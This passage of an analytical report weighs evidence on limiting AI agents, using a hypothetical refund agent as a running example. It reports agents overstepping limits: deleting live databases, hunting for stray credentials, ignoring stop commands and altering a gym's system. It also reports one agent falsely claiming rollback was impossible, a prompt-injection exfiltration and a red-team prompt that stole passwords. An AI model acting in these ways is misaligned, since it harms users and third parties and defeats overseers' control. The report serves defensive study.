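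By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

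Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions would also rise if agents with more freedom went wrong more often. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute may be too late to interrupt. The refund agent makes about 333 decisions a day with nobody watching, so the retailer can't count on interruptions.

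Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval for an action. An agent that asks many questions may therefore still not ask before taking a risky action.

Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

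That 0.8% is a share of tool calls, not of tasks. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit many files before it does anything irreversible. If a task takes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The refund agent normally makes three calls per case, and one emails the customer, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action. At least a third of its calls are therefore irreversible.

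Anthropic could not check the classifications by hand, for privacy reasons. Some of the actions may have been simulations, and some customers may review their agents' work in ways Anthropic cannot see. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Within weeks of the launch, the company noticed approval fatigue, meaning that people gave each request less attention as they saw more of them.

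The 93% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because a careful user would approve 95% of requests if 95% of them were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be better evidence.

The retailer can measure that share by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 50 refunds it knows are wrong into the cases employees review, and sets the payment system to block those 50 whatever the employees decide. If employees approve 20 of them, they are catching 60% of errors, not the 80% the retailer assumed when calculating its break-even rates. Repeating the test every few months would show whether their attention is slipping.

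Anthropic responded by reducing the number of requests. It put Claude Code in a sandbox where the agent can change files in its own workspace but has no network access by default, so most actions need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure whether people examine the remaining requests more carefully. The refund agent's permission limits similarly reduce the number of reviews, because employees review only the roughly 3% of 10,000 cases that hit a limit.

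Anthropic also built auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks an agent's actions. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to exceed its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise approve everything, but not as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. Auto mode stops the agent and escalates to the user if it blocks three actions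 in a row or 20 in one session.

### What companies build and what vendors disclose

Agents in production tend to be simpler than those in research. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of these respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, and 68% of them said ten or fewer.

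In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, engineers had set the agent's sequence of steps in advance. One agent prepares insurance approvals by checking the patient's cover, reviewing medical need and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates software failures and writes bug reports, but cannot change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

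The refund agent's fixed procedure and short runs would be typical of the deployed agents. Its test protocol would be unusual, because three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. These teams also gave security lower priority than quality, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data.

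Many of the participants came from Pan and colleagues' professional networks. The study covers systems that reached users, not projects that companies abandoned, so it shows that tight limits are common among deployed agents but not that the limits are why those agents reached users. The data is from April to November 2025, and newer agents may run for longer.

**Stop controls.** A company that buys an agent relies partly on the vendor to limit it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, although they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A retailer on such a platform would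 have to shut down all its other agents to stop the one that pays refunds.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents. They found no results from developers' internal safety tests for 25, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

These counts are based on documents and don't show whether the safeguards work. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. An agent may have an undocumented stop button, and a documented one may fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. Before buying, the retailer should ask the vendor how to stop one agent without stopping the others, then test that method.

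### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that users had described in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to search for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. It found such cases in 4,367 posts, which described 6,623 separate failures.

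The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories. In 498 failures (7.5%), the agent acted outside the task, which the researchers call unsanctioned scope expansion. In another 276 (4.2%), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking first.

**Both percentages are shares of the 6,623 reported failures**, not of agent runs, users or posts. Nobody knows how many runs the posts cover, so the 7.5% cannot be compared with the 19.2% of runs in which agents overstepped on AuthorizationBench. Each share also depends on how many other failures people report. If complaints about slow agents doubled, the share about scope expansion would fall even if agents overstepped just as often.

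People are also more likely to post about failures that annoy or shock them. Mittal and colleagues left out cases in which an agent couldn't do the task, so the figures don't cover ordinary mistakes. On a validation sample of 95 posts, the classifier was correct about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures people identified.

The researchers then showed written scenarios to 73 frequent agent users to find out what they had experienced. Each person rated five categories, so each category got 14 to 17 ratings. The table compares some of the answers with the Reddit figures.

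| What the agent does | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Agrees with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters the user or apologizes too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
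| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 categories, a failure's rank on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so a low number of complaints about leaks or bypassed controls does not show that they are rare. Similarly, if the retailer relied on complaints to find the refund agent's errors, it would hear from customers whose valid claims the agent refused, but mostly not from customers who received money they weren't owed.

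Participants who had experienced a failure tended to suggest practical remedies, such as rewriting the agent's instructions or checking its work by hand. Those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Rewriting instructions was the most common remedy overall, although instructions are the weakest kind of limit.

### Widening limits in stages

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is one of the organizations that contributed case studies to IMDA's framework. It introduced coding assistants in phases and widened their limits as it went. A single rollout has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many failures the phases prevented. But an organization that adds access in steps can more easily trace a new kind of failure to the access it added last, and remove that access.

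Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also released their agents to their own employees first, because errors inside the company do less harm and experts are available to catch them.

The retailer could add a stage to its own rollout, based on the four levels of human involvement that IMDA describes. Between the stage where the agent drafts decisions and the stage where it pays refunds of up to $20, it could look up orders and draft emails by itself while an employee still approved each payment.

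An agent's record at one stage is a good guide to the next only if the conditions are similar. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, discovered this in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue first tried an OpenClaw agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she agreed, and it started deleting messages without waiting for her approval.

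In a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was too large for the agent's context. This triggered compaction, in which software replaces older parts of the context with a summary, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. If that explanation is right, testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because the context never filled up. The retailer would run the same risk if it tested the agent on one-line complaints and then let it handle customers who send 40 messages.

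If the agent had been allowed to read email but not delete it, it would have done no harm when it lost the instruction. Yue sent it messages including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on working. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she describes having to run to the computer to stop it. A control that revoked the agent's access to the email account would not have depended on how the model interpreted a message.

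### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it not to make any changes. That instruction was the only barrier. The agent should have been working on a copy, with no access to the live database. Lemkin found out after the deletion, too late to prevent it by stopping the agent. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit then began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

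PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains for its services, but it also let anyone holding it delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same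 volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too.

The two accounts differ on why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted to particular operations and that nothing warned PocketOS about this. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest possible access, covering the whole account, but says Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. A project token would have covered less data, but it might still have let the agent delete the volume if the volume belonged to that project.

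Several limits were therefore missing, including least privilege for the token. PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands, but they did not stop the agent. Removing a delete tool would not have helped either, because the agent could run commands and had found a working credential. Before deployment, an engineer at the retailer should log in to the agent's environment, search it for passwords and tokens, and try each one.

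The deletion was a single call, so nobody could have halted the agent in time, even with OpenAI's 35-second halt. A delay before the deletion would have left time to undo it. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours for this reason, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay there. The retailer should check its own systems for this kind of gap. They might, for example, hold refunds for an hour when an employee enters them on screen, but not when the agent submits them.

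PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards from the text in its context. In the Replit case, the agent was also wrong about whether the data was recoverable. The record of tool calls is better evidence, provided the agent cannot edit it.

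### When an agent reaches someone else's system

An agent can also harm people who never agreed to its use. ASD, the Australian intelligence agency whose cyber centre led the six-agency guidance, describes a case that ABC News reported in August 2026 (ASD, 2026). An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

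The user got what they asked for, so this would count as a success on a measure of task success. The gym's system could have prevented the harm by refusing any request from one customer to change another's place on the list. Halting the agent might have prevented further changes but would not have restored the other customer's place. ASD extends the six agencies' low-risk rule to individuals, and warns organizations with online services that agents may find and exploit weaknesses quickly. The retailer's customers may file claims using their own agents, which the retailer cannot halt. Its order and payment systems should therefore apply the same checks to every request, whether a person or an agent sent it.

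AI developers have had similar failures during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases from that year in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. The models gave too little weight to signs that their targets were real. The exercises lacked a working network block. To stop the models, someone would have had to notice that traffic was leaving the test, which is difficult when everyone believes the test is isolated from the internet.

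The retailer takes a comparable risk when it replays 10,000 old claims with the payment tool disconnected. If someone forgot to disconnect it, the test could pay real refunds. The $15,000 daily limit would limit the loss to that amount per day. A better precaution is to try a payment from the test environment beforehand and confirm that it fails.

A network block can work as designed and still let data out. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that outside researchers reported before any known theft. The agent could connect only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network rule checked the destination but not whose account was receiving the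 data. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credential.

### Why counting incidents does not give a failure rate

These cases came to light because they were striking and somebody chose to publish them. The number of incidents that become public is roughly

reported incidents = runs × failure rate × share of failures that become public.

Ten reported incidents could come from failure rates that differ by a factor of 1,000. There could have been a million runs with a failure rate of one in 1,000, if 1% of failures became public, or 100 million runs with a failure rate of one in a million, if 10% did.

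METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show whose models misbehave more often. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and listed those it considered most interesting.

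No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that had done so would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

Incident lists compiled from news reports can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so a total based on such entries would overstate the loss in this case.

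Companies' own tallies call for particular caution, because companies that sell agents have an incentive to count failures narrowly, and those that sell protection against them have an incentive to count broadly. Crane supports the case against Cursor with a list of earlier failures, but had already contacted lawyers by then. Railway's reply to Crane promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code also come from a vendor, but they are more useful than most because they include denominators and unflattering results, such as the 17% of dangerous actions that auto mode missed.

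Incidents are most useful as test cases, because the retailer can test for a failure without knowing how often it happens. The retailer can fill the agent's context until it compacts, leave a fake credential where the agent might find it, and send a stop message while the agent is working.

### Where field data and benchmarks agree

Both kinds of evidence show that agents overstep their limits even without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log records one agent that deleted shared branches of a software project after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced similar behavior in AuthorizationBench.

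In both the experiments and the field cases, one cause was the failure of the tool or credential the agent tried first. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, models often turned to a more powerful tool after a narrower one had failed. The PocketOS agent looked for another credential when the one it had didn't work. An agent in Anthropic's log searched through settings and files for other tokens after a login error. The field cases cannot show how common this is, but they make it unlikely that the experimental result comes only from the use of artificial tasks.

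The two kinds of evidence conflict most over human approval. AuthorizationBench simulates a vigilant user and Kim and colleagues assume one in their scoring, but Claude Code's real users approve 93% of the requests they see. If they approved malicious requests at the same rate, 93% of the attacks whose only obstacle was a warning would still succeed. Real users are probably more careful with obviously suspicious requests, but results that assume perfect reviewers are too optimistic.

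Artificial attacks may also be easier to catch than real mistakes. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of the real oversteps. Part of the difference may be because the two sets contain different kinds of action.

An agent that resists most attacks in a benchmark can also be vulnerable to attacks the benchmark doesn't cover. Anthropic reports that in one prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed ordinary set-up steps, but also asked the agent to read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeats, because the request appeared to come from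 its own user. A limit on outgoing connections would have prevented this, whoever typed the prompt.

Benchmarks also suggest that agents can handle longer tasks than people usually give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet in early January 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts how long the agent runs. Anthropic still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true for a user who can discard a bad result and try again, but a deployer with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% has good reason to give its agent much shorter tasks than those it completes half the time.
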